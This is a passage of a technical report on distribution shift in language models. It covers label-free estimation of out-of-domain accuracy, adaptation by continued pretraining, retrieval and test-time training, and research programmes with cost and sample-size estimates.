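Uppaal and colleagues accept that refusing all OOD text is conservative. They contrast it with selective prediction, where the model refuses only when its confidence is low, whatever the domain. Selective prediction suits a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, provided that confidence still indicates accuracy in the new domain.

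### Estimating accuracy without labels

An estimate of the classifier's accuracy in the new domain would be more useful than an alarm. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can estimate accuracy for every classifier and every kind of shift. Labelled source data, unlabelled target data and an assumption about the shift determine the accuracy only if they also determine P(Y|X) in the target domain.

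Here is a made-up example. A classifier calls a review positive if it contains the word "great". In the source domain, half the reviews are positive, and the word occurs in 90% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. On a new website, 84% of reviews contain the word. There are two simple explanations:

- Label shift: the new site has more positive reviews, but people use the word as before. Then 90% of its reviews are positive, and the classifier's accuracy is 88%.
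- Covariate shift: the word is more common, but it says as much about the verdict as before. Then 75% of the reviews with the word are positive and 87.5% of those without it are negative, so the accuracy is 77%.

The unlabelled reviews fit both explanations equally well. A developer who reports a single figure has chosen between them, perhaps without realising it.

#### A confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. It needs one classifier, some labelled source data that wasn't used for training, and unlabelled target data:

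1. Measure the classifier's error rate on the labelled source data. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence level below which exactly 10% of these source texts fall. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. Count the target texts with confidence below 0.72. If they make up 23% of the total, the estimated accuracy is 77%.

The method assumes that the same threshold makes the number of texts below it match the number of errors in each domain. The texts below the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. Garg and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the highest probability with the negative entropy, Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), which uses the probabilities of all the labels.

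A simpler estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, but neural networks are often overconfident. With DistilBERT on Amazon reviews by new users, this estimate was wrong by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Calibrating the model's confidence on source data reduced the error to 2.4 points. The threshold method was wrong by about 1.6 points with or without calibration. On the toxic comments in CivilComments, the threshold method was wrong by 7.1 points, and the best of the other methods by 10.8.

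The errors were largest on image datasets where the target classes contained subgroups absent from the training data. On these datasets, the calibrated entropy version was wrong by 6.6 to 18.3 points, although the other methods did worse. New subgroups, such as a new kind of product or complaint, are common in text too.

Garg and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model with one reliable feature and one spurious one, the method's estimate stays correct when only the strength of the spurious correlation changes. The method overestimates accuracy if the target domain lacks the clearest examples, those in which the reliable feature takes its most extreme values.

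If the true accuracy is 80%, labelling 400 random target texts gives an estimate with an average error of about 1.6 points, the same as the threshold method's error on Amazon reviews. Labelling only 20 texts gives an average error of about 7.1 points, the same as the method's error on CivilComments. Estimates without labels are therefore most useful when a developer has to monitor many domains, or when labelling requires an expensive expert. For a single new domain, a few hours of labelling is usually safer because it requires no assumption about the shift.

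#### Agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses several classifiers and builds on the linear trend that often links ID and OOD accuracy. Fitting that trend normally requires target labels, but measuring how often two classifiers give the same answer does not.

They found that ID and OOD agreement between pairs of neural networks often lie on a line too. When accuracy follows a strong linear trend, the agreement line has almost the same slope and intercept. This gives the following procedure:

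1. Train several classifiers for the task and measure their accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For each pair, measure the share of source texts and the share of target texts on which the two agree.
3. Put all these shares on the probit scale and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
4. If the fit is good, apply the same line to each classifier's source accuracy.

For example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, a source accuracy of 90% gives an estimated target accuracy of about 80%.

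A second version also uses how often each classifier agrees with the others on the target data. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of classifier i on the probit scale, gᵢⱼ the agreement between classifiers i and j on the same scale, and s the slope, with a prime marking values for the target domain. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then

½(a′ᵢ + a′ⱼ) = g′ᵢⱼ + s × [½(aᵢ + aⱼ) − gᵢⱼ].

The target accuracies a′ᵢ and a′ⱼ are the only unknowns. Three classifiers give three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies.

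On eight image shifts with a clear trend, this version's average error was 0.3 to 3.9 points. The error was about 5 points on tissue slides from a new hospital and on photographs from new wildlife cameras, where accuracy does not follow a clear trend. The agreement trend was also weak in both cases, so a developer would have had a warning without labels. The matching slopes and intercepts seem to be specific to neural networks. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, sometimes had linear trends, but their accuracy and agreement lines differed.

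#### Does it work for fine-tuned language models?

The method needs classifiers that don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels and each is right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of texts if their errors are independent, but on all of them if their errors are identical. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model could easily make similar errors on a new domain, which would make the estimate too high.

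Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the copies differ. Starting each copy with a different random output layer gave matching lines. Shuffling the training data, or training each copy on a different sample of it, left the copies agreeing too often on the target data. On questions about Reddit comments, the average error was 3.5% with random output layers, 9.6% with shuffled data and 13.9% with different samples. (These are percentages of the true score, so an error of 3.5% on a score of 70 would be about 2.5 points.)

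They also combined fine-tuned models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The table compares the second version of the agreement method with the confidence threshold, again as a percentage of the true score.

| Source | Target | Error, agreement (%) | Error, confidence threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia) | Reddit comments | 3.6 | 19.1 |
| SQuAD | Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 24.4 |
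| SQuAD | New York Times articles | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | new Wikipedia passages | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| MNLI (inference) | other genres in MNLI | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI (image captions) | 2.9 | 6.3 |

The comparison on the question-answering shifts does not use quite the same measure for every method. The threshold method had to predict how often the answer matches exactly, because it has no obvious version for F1. Accuracy also barely changes on three of the six shifts (the New York Times, new Wikipedia passages and other MNLI genres), so a baseline that assumes no change would do well there, but the study does not report one. The results on Reddit comments and Amazon reviews are more informative because performance falls further there.

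Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts where the agreement trend was weak, all of which involved images. On the twelve they list separately, the agreement method was wrong by 10% to 74%, and the confidence threshold was more accurate on eleven of them. The agreement method also failed on text when checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining, answered questions without fine-tuning. The checkpoints' ID and OOD scores were only weakly related. A developer with one chatbot and no fine-tuned variants therefore can't assume that the method will work.

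A good linear fit also does not guarantee a correct estimate. If the new domain uses the same texts but a different definition of "neutral", the classifiers agree exactly as often as before, but their accuracy falls. Garg and colleagues proved that all methods without labels have this limitation.

### Adapting the model

Unlabelled text can also change how a model handles the new domain. Developers can train the model further on this text, let it look up passages from the text while it answers, or update it on the inputs it has to answer. These methods supply information about the distribution of inputs, P(X). They help to the extent that better knowledge of the domain's vocabulary, style and facts improves the model's answers.

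#### Continued pretraining

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, continued RoBERTa-base's pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. Each collection contained between 2 and 8 billion tokens. They also tried an alternative that needed much less compute because it used only the texts in the final task's training set, without their labels. After either kind of training, they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs.

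| Task | No extra pretraining | Domain text | Task text | Domain, then task text | Text from an unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (biomedical) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RCT (biomedical) | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| ACL-ARC (computer science) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| SciERC (computer science) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| HyperPartisan (news) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
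| AGNews (news) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness (reviews) | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| IMDb (reviews) | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Domain text raised the score by an average of 2.8 points, task text by 2.0 and both together by 3.5. The average gain from domain text falls to 1.4 points without ACL-ARC, which has only 139 test examples and a baseline score that varied widely between runs. The gains tended to be larger in the scientific domains, whose vocabulary overlaps least with RoBERTa's original pretraining text.

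The final column shows results after pretraining on an unrelated domain, such as Amazon reviews before a biomedical task, to check whether any additional text would have helped. This lowered the score on five of the eight tasks. The largest fall, 10 points on HyperPartisan, was measured on a test set of only 65 articles. These losses suggest that training on the wrong domain erased something useful the model had learned. Adapting to one task can also hurt another in the same domain. After training on the unlabelled text of RCT, the model scored 80.4 on ChemProt, compared with 81.9 with no extra pretraining.

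The text's relevance mattered more than its quantity. Gururangan and colleagues limited RCT to 500 labelled examples and compared how much computation each option required.

| Extra text | Size | Training steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79.3 |
| The 500 task texts | 80 KB | 200 | 79.8 |
| 500 nearest sentences in the domain text for each task text | 24 MB | 9,000 | 81.7 |
| Other texts collected for the same task | 27 MB | 8,800 | 83.4 |
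| Biomedical papers | 47 GB | 12,500 | 82.5 |

Training on the unlabelled texts that people had collected for the task worked better than training on a set of papers more than a thousand times as large. For a deployed model, the closest equivalent to those texts is a log of real user inputs, if the developer is allowed to train on it.

All these scores come after fine-tuning on labelled examples from the target task, so they show that unlabelled text makes target labels more useful, but not that it can replace them. To test whether it can, one could, for example, continue pretraining on tweets, fine-tune on labelled Amazon reviews and measure accuracy on tweets. RoBERTa is also small by current standards. A model that has already learned from most of a domain's public text probably gains less, though private or recent text may still help.

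#### Retrieval

A developer can also leave the weights alone and give the model access to text from the new domain. Gururangan and colleagues mention one such method, the nearest-neighbour language model of Khandelwal and colleagues, which requires no further training. It stores a vector for every position in the new text, together with the word that comes next. When the model has to predict a word, the program finds the stored positions with the most similar vectors and combines two predictions:

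p(w) = λ p_neighbours(w) + (1 − λ) p_model(w).

Suppose the model gives a technical term a probability of 10%, but the term comes next in 60% of the similar passages, weighted by similarity. With λ = 0.25, its probability rises to 22.5%.

Current systems more often search for whole passages and add them to the prompt. Neither method changes the original model, so retrieval causes no forgetting, and the developer can update or delete the stored text at any time. Instead of further training, retrieval requires storage and extra computation each time the model is used. Storing a vector of 1,024 numbers at two bytes each for all 7.55 billion tokens of the biomedical collection would take about 15 terabytes before compression. Storing passages takes far less space, but adding them makes every prompt longer.

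Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact or a term. It helps less when the meaning of the labels changes, because unlabelled passages don't contain the right labels.

#### Training at test time

Test-time training updates a model on the inputs that it has to answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, do this by lowering the perplexity of the inputs, so that the model becomes better at predicting the users' own text. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

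1. Collect unlabelled test inputs and calculate the model's perplexity on each.
2. Select the inputs with high perplexity and give them more weight.
3. Update the model to lower its perplexity on these inputs.
4. Use the adapted model to answer questions from the domain.

This resembles continued pretraining on task text, except that the text comes from the test inputs. Hu and colleagues give evidence that lower perplexity on inputs goes with more accurate answers. On their own benchmark, AdaptEval, they report gains of at least 20% over the original models in adapting to specialist knowledge. If the gain is relative, a model that scored 30 would reach at least 36.

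Training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it once, and the developer has to store the changed weights. Long runs of similar inputs can also cause the same kind of forgetting as fine-tuning, and the same remedies are available. The method trains on text that users wrote rather than on the model's own guesses, which is one safeguard against the training going wrong.

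Reinforcement learning at test time lacks that safeguard if the reward comes from the model's own answers. One form samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the model for giving it. Suppose a wrong answer comes up 30% of the time and the right one 25%. With the reward and penalty from the earlier reinforcement learning example, where exp(1/β) was 16, the wrong answer rises to 87% and the right one falls to under 5%. If the most common answer had been right, the same update would have raised accuracy from 30% to 87%. The method therefore works only where the model is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake. A fair baseline is to take the most common of several answers without training, since the training mostly teaches the model to give that answer on the first attempt.

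Repeated updates of this kind can make a model collapse, so that it gives the same confident answers whether or not they are right. Confidence and agreement rise in either case, so a small set of labelled target examples would reveal the collapse, but neither of the label-free estimates described above would.

*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a model without updating its weights, so the adaptation can't overwrite what the model learned in training. The method starts with an empty store of rules. As the model answers a stream of inputs, the system distils lessons from past answers into new rules meant to improve later answers. The system never has access to the correct answers, so a mistaken rule could affect many later answers until someone removes it.

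### Comparing adapted and unadapted models

An adapted model has already processed text from the target domain, so its score there is not comparable with the score of a model that hasn't. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues treat adaptation as a separate problem and test their models without it to measure robustness to unforeseen shifts.

A fair comparison of two models on a new domain either leaves both unadapted or adapts both with the same text and the same amount of computation. Suppose model A scores 70 on the new domain, while model B scores 72 before adaptation and 78 after continued pretraining on text from that domain. Comparing 78 with 70 gives model B an 8-point advantage, but 6 of those points come from the adaptation. Model A might gain just as much from the same text.

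The test also has to match how people will use the model. If a developer adapts the model once and then deploys it, the adaptation texts should be separate from the test texts. Test-time training adapts the model on the test inputs, which is legitimate if such inputs are also available in deployment. The score can then depend on how many inputs arrive together and in what order. In both cases, the adaptation text must not contain the test answers.

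Developers should report scores on the source domain and on a third domain, before and after adaptation, to show what the model has forgotten. They should also report how many labelled target examples they used to choose settings, because an ordinary model fine-tuned on those examples might have done just as well.

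## Which research programmes have been proposed, and how could each be tested?

Since 2020, researchers have recommended several directions, including adapting models to new domains. They rarely say what result would show that a direction had failed.

### What the published agendas asked for

After comparing 13 models in 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested three directions for research: better detection of out-of-distribution text, an explanation of why pretraining makes models more robust, and new self-supervised objectives. On the first, Uppaal and colleagues have since detected distant domains almost perfectly with a model that had not been fine-tuned. On the second, Tu and colleagues traced part of the benefit of pretraining to rare counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. On the third, it seems that nobody has yet compared two objectives in a controlled experiment.

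In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a broader agenda for machine learning. They ask for benchmarks of "wild" shifts that cause large drops in performance, including events that are hard even for humans, and for tests in which a system's outputs change its own environment. A benchmark of only wild shifts would have the same selection bias as BOSS. They also propose unusual sources of training data, models that adapt quickly after deployment without learning from poisoned inputs, and anomaly detectors that help separate harmless oddities from hazards. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the agenda's four problem areas (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety).

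Hupkes and colleagues proposed an agenda for evaluation in their 2023 taxonomy in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. More than 30% of the studies tested generalisation across domains, and only 3% were motivated by fairness. A growing share relied on "assumed" shifts, meaning the researchers claimed to test generalisation without examining how the test data related to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that large and often private pretraining corpora are the main cause. More than a fifth of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially split or generated data, and very few studies of any kind had checked whether results on such data predict results on natural text.

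GenBench researchers propose that papers include an "evaluation card" that classifies each experiment on five points. For T5-large, moved from Amazon reviews to tweets, the card would show a practical motivation, generalisation across domains, naturally occurring data, a shift between fine-tuning and testing, and a "full" shift, because both the inputs and the meaning of "neutral" changed. The researchers also want a shared testing platform that no single group controls. The University of Amsterdam (2023) described this five-point taxonomy as the first result of the larger GenBench project. Two years later, *Robustness in Large Language Models* still found no standard definitions of robustness and no unified benchmarks.

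In another 2023 survey, Li and colleagues call for one benchmark that covers natural shifts, challenge sets and attacks, because a method that helps with one can hurt another. For instance, filtering biased examples out of the training data may raise accuracy on challenge sets but lower it on natural shifts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, also a 2023 survey, warns that sensitivity to systematic biases may inflate models' accuracy. Its later version, presented at the EMNLP conference, names four directions: features that cause the label instead of merely accompanying it, better training data and prompts, alignment through reinforcement learning, and combinations of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Of these, reinforcement learning has since received by far the most attention, although mostly for reasons unrelated to domain shift.

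More recent agendas tend to use "robustness" and "distribution shift" more broadly. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) came out of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. It asks for theory and tools that make safety a design requirement alongside accuracy, and acknowledges that safety is harder to define for chatbots, where it depends on context. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the philanthropic funder's priorities for 2026. One aim, described in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, concerns behaviour more than accuracy on tweets: to explain why models still learn goals that fail under distribution shift, pressure or extended interaction. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, drew up research challenges after a workshop with eight AI companies. The government plan behind these challenges calls for work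 on adversarial robustness, or resistance to attacks.

### Five programmes and what would refute them

The proposals that concern natural shifts fall into five programmes.

| Programme | Hypothesis | What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | More varied text, or a different objective, raises accuracy on new domains | Number of sources; objective | Amount of text, network, fine-tuning | Narrow and broad mixtures do equally well |
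| Post-training | Staying close to the base model preserves accuracy outside the tuning domain | KL penalty, replay or weight averaging | Base model, tuning data, source score | Ordinary fine-tuning does equally well |
| Worst-case objectives | Training on the worst-off groups also helps domains outside those groups | Weights on the groups | Data, groups, total computation | Equal or hand-chosen weights do equally well |
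| Adaptation at test time | Updating a model on unlabelled text helps more than putting that text in its prompt | What the system does with the text | The text, total computation, number of labels | Retrieval does equally well |
| Evaluation with public training data | Gaps in the pretraining text cause failures on new domains | Whether the pretraining text covers the domain | The rest of pretraining | Removing the domain makes no difference |

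"Equally well" has to mean that the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter, because a real difference is often not statistically significant in a small study.

The costs below are rough estimates for computing alone, and salaries will often cost more. The estimates assume six operations per weight for each training token, a GPU that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, and a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

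#### Pretraining

A researcher could compare mixtures of one, four, 16 and 64 sources with the same number of tokens, training models on each mixture with two objectives (predicting the next word and filling gaps). Each combination should be run three times with different sources, so that one poor source doesn't determine the result. The 24 runs would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, or $8,000, for models with 1 billion weights each trained on 20 billion tokens, and about 196,000 GPU-hours, or $390,000, for models with 7 billion weights each trained on 140 billion tokens.

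All mixtures must exclude text that resembles the target domains, because the mixture of 64 sources is the most likely to contain such text and could score highest for that reason alone. The test compares the models' accuracy on the target domains after identical fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues have run the closest experiment on images, and Behnia and colleagues have run the closest on artificial text.

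#### Worst-case objectives

Sagawa, Oren, Xie and their colleagues developed the main methods, and *RobustDebias* (2026) applies distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to social bias in language models. Evidence is missing for domains outside the training groups, so the main measures should be average and worst accuracy on those domains. Training a 7-billion-parameter model three times on each of three data mixtures (the default, equal shares and one chosen by group DRO) would cost about $150,000.

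*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that existing corrections cover only the differences between domains that a model can capture from the text. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of literal reviews and 50% of ironic ones, and no feature it can detect distinguishes the two. If the share of ironic reviews rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy falls from 86% to 74%, but an estimate that adjusts only for visible features such as topic stays at 86%. The paper derives a bound that allows for such hidden variables and that developers can optimise directly. Such a bound generally needs an assumption about how much the hidden variable can matter, so a fair test would fix that assumption before anyone looks at the target scores.

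#### Adaptation at test time

Hu and colleagues work on updating the model's weights, and other groups work on retrieval or stored rules. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) argues for agentic systems, which take several steps, such as searching or running code, before they answer. One experiment can compare all these approaches if each gets the same text and the same total computation. An agent that uses 20 times as much computation as one ordinary attempt should be compared with 20 such attempts by the unadapted model.

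The main measure is accuracy on held-out target texts, with scores on the source domain and a third domain as secondary measures. Some runs should also include poisoned inputs, a danger that Hendrycks and colleagues raised in 2021. Updating a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 35 minutes, so 500 such runs would cost about $600. Labelling would cost more, because annotators would need 280 hours to label 400 texts in each of 42 domains at one minute per text.

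#### Evaluation with public training data

If a model's pretraining text is public, as Pythia's is, researchers can search it for material similar to each test example and check whether accuracy is lower where they find little. This requires no retraining, but it shows only a correlation, because topics that people rarely write about may also be harder. A stronger test is to remove one domain from the corpus, replace it with the same amount of other text and retrain the model. Retraining a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens costs about $330 each time. Researchers would then compare the change in accuracy on the removed domain with the change on domains that stayed in.

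*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) controls the shift differently, by testing code generation in esoteric programming languages, which hardly anyone uses, and taking performance in mainstream languages as the in-distribution reference. The same problems can be set in both, so the problems themselves need not get harder. Writing the solutions may still be harder, because many esoteric languages make simple programs long and awkward. The test also differs greatly from the natural shifts that users meet.

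*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examines whether a low OOD score reveals the cause of a failure in question answering. Models with public training data would also help answer this question, because researchers can count how often a suspected shortcut gives the right answer in that data.

### One design in detail: does a KL penalty preserve robustness?

The post-training programme needs the fewest resources to test thoroughly. The proposed test compares ordinary fine-tuning with the same fine-tuning plus a KL penalty, to see whether a newly learned task transfers to other domains. Shenfeld, Kotha and others have instead studied how to limit forgetting.

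First, the researchers have to decide what gain would matter. In six of the seven tasks that Calderon and colleagues studied, the average drop was 3 points or less, so a gain of 1 point would close at least a third of it. To detect a mean gain of d points with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

independent shifts, where s is the standard deviation of the gains between shifts. In the BOSS comparison, FreeLB's gains had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With d = 1, this gives 42 shifts. (A t-test needs about two more.) With the 15 shifts in BOSS, a study would detect a true gain of 1 point only about 35% of the time.

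The figure of 42 is itself uncertain:

- A standard deviation estimated from 15 values is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 3.6, which corresponds to between 22 and 104 shifts.
- With the alternative toxicity scores in the BOSS paper, the standard deviation is about 3.6, and the study needs about 100 shifts.
- Without the attacked comments of AdvCivil, the standard deviation of the published gains is 1.9, and 28 shifts are enough.

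#### What correlation does to the number

If every pair of gains had a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of shifts would provide only as much information as ten independent ones, so no benchmark could reach the required 42. If gains are correlated only within tasks, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of targets per task and r is their correlation. With three targets and r = 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so the study needs 67 shifts. Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding targets to the same task.

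Averaging repeated training runs can reduce the number of independent shifts needed. If the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a variance of 4.5, which would be most of the variance of 5.3 observed between shifts. Averaging five runs per method reduces the 4.5 to 0.9, so 14 shifts would be enough. If the run-to-run standard deviation is only 0.8 points, as for BERT-base on MRPC, averaging five runs reduces the number of shifts only from 42 to 34.

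#### The study

A cautious design has 24 tasks, each with one source domain and three natural target domains, for 72 shifts. The researchers fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter base model whose pretraining data is public, five times on each task with each of the two methods, for 240 runs. They use separate development domains to choose the learning rate for both methods and the strength of the penalty, trying ten settings per method and task. Among settings whose source score is within half a point of the best, they pick the one that does best on the development domains. This rule prevents a method from ranking higher just because its models learned the task less thoroughly.

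Each run makes three passes through 30,000 examples of 200 tokens each and takes about an hour. The 720 runs, including those for tuning, would cost under $2,000. Assembling 72 shifts with consistent labels would take far more time and money.

The main result is the difference in target score, averaged over runs, then over the three targets, then over tasks. If the assumptions above hold, its 95% confidence interval will extend about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate. A measured gain of 0.2 points would give an interval from −0.5 to 0.9, which excludes the 1-point gain the study is designed to detect. A measured gain of 1.2 points would show that the penalty helps, but the true gain could still be below 1 point.

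The smaller grants in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, worth up to $1 million over one to three years, would cover even the expensive pretraining comparison at 7 billion parameters. The larger grants range from $1 million to $5 million. Applicants would still have to show that their work advances the programme's aims, which concern the risks of frontier AI systems.

### Would scaling make this work unnecessary?

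The case for relying on scale is that users want correct answers on their own text, and better general-purpose models have often raised scores on such text by more than robustness methods have. Across sentiment domains, GPT-4 beat the best fine-tuned model by 3 points, while FreeLB's average gain on BOSS was about 1 point. Hupkes and colleagues mention a more radical argument, which they call provocative and don't endorse. Most uses of a model trained on an extremely large English corpus may already be close to in-distribution, so little shift would remain.

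Scaling could also shrink the source drop just by moving models up a trend line. The table extends the hypothetical line used earlier, logit(OOD) = 0.8 × logit(ID) − 0.6, to much more accurate models.

| ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Source drop (points) | OOD errors per ID error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| 99 | 95.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

The last column supports the other side. Errors become rare everywhere, but relatively more concentrated in the unfamiliar domain. A drop of 0.6 points hardly matters to someone sorting film reviews, but seven times as many errors as expected could matter a great deal to a hospital that relied on the 99.9% accuracy measured elsewhere.

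Kramár and colleagues write that large-scale pretraining has generally improved OOD robustness, but that modern language models remain vulnerable to many shifts in production, such as long inputs and conversations with many turns. Their first probes failed on long inputs despite using a large model's activations, so a capable model doesn't guarantee that a small classifier attached to it will be robust.

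More data of the usual kind may not be enough either. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that detectors of machine-written text perform worse on benchmarks absent from their training data, and that training on several pooled benchmarks doesn't fully solve the problem. This evidence concerns labelled data for one task, not larger models. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that driving systems still failed in rare road situations after training on internet data and petabytes of driving data. That evidence is old and comes from another field, but the argument about rare events also applies to text.

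Some failures come from missing information. If a hidden variable changes, or a new department uses "urgent" in its own way, a model can't work out the right answer from general ability alone. A stronger model can make better use of a written definition or a few examples if someone supplies them.

For raising average accuracy on common kinds of English text, scaling currently looks like a better use of resources than dedicated robustness work. The case for dedicated work is stronger for small models, rare domains and uses where a few errors have serious consequences. To test whether scaling will make that work unnecessary, researchers could repeat the KL-penalty study on base models of several sizes, using target texts written after every model's training cutoff. If scaling is enough, both the target drop and the gain from the penalty should shrink towards zero as the models improve. Detecting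 a 1-point fall in the gain between two sizes takes 42 independent shifts if the gains at the two sizes have a correlation of 0.5, and 84 if they are uncorrelated.
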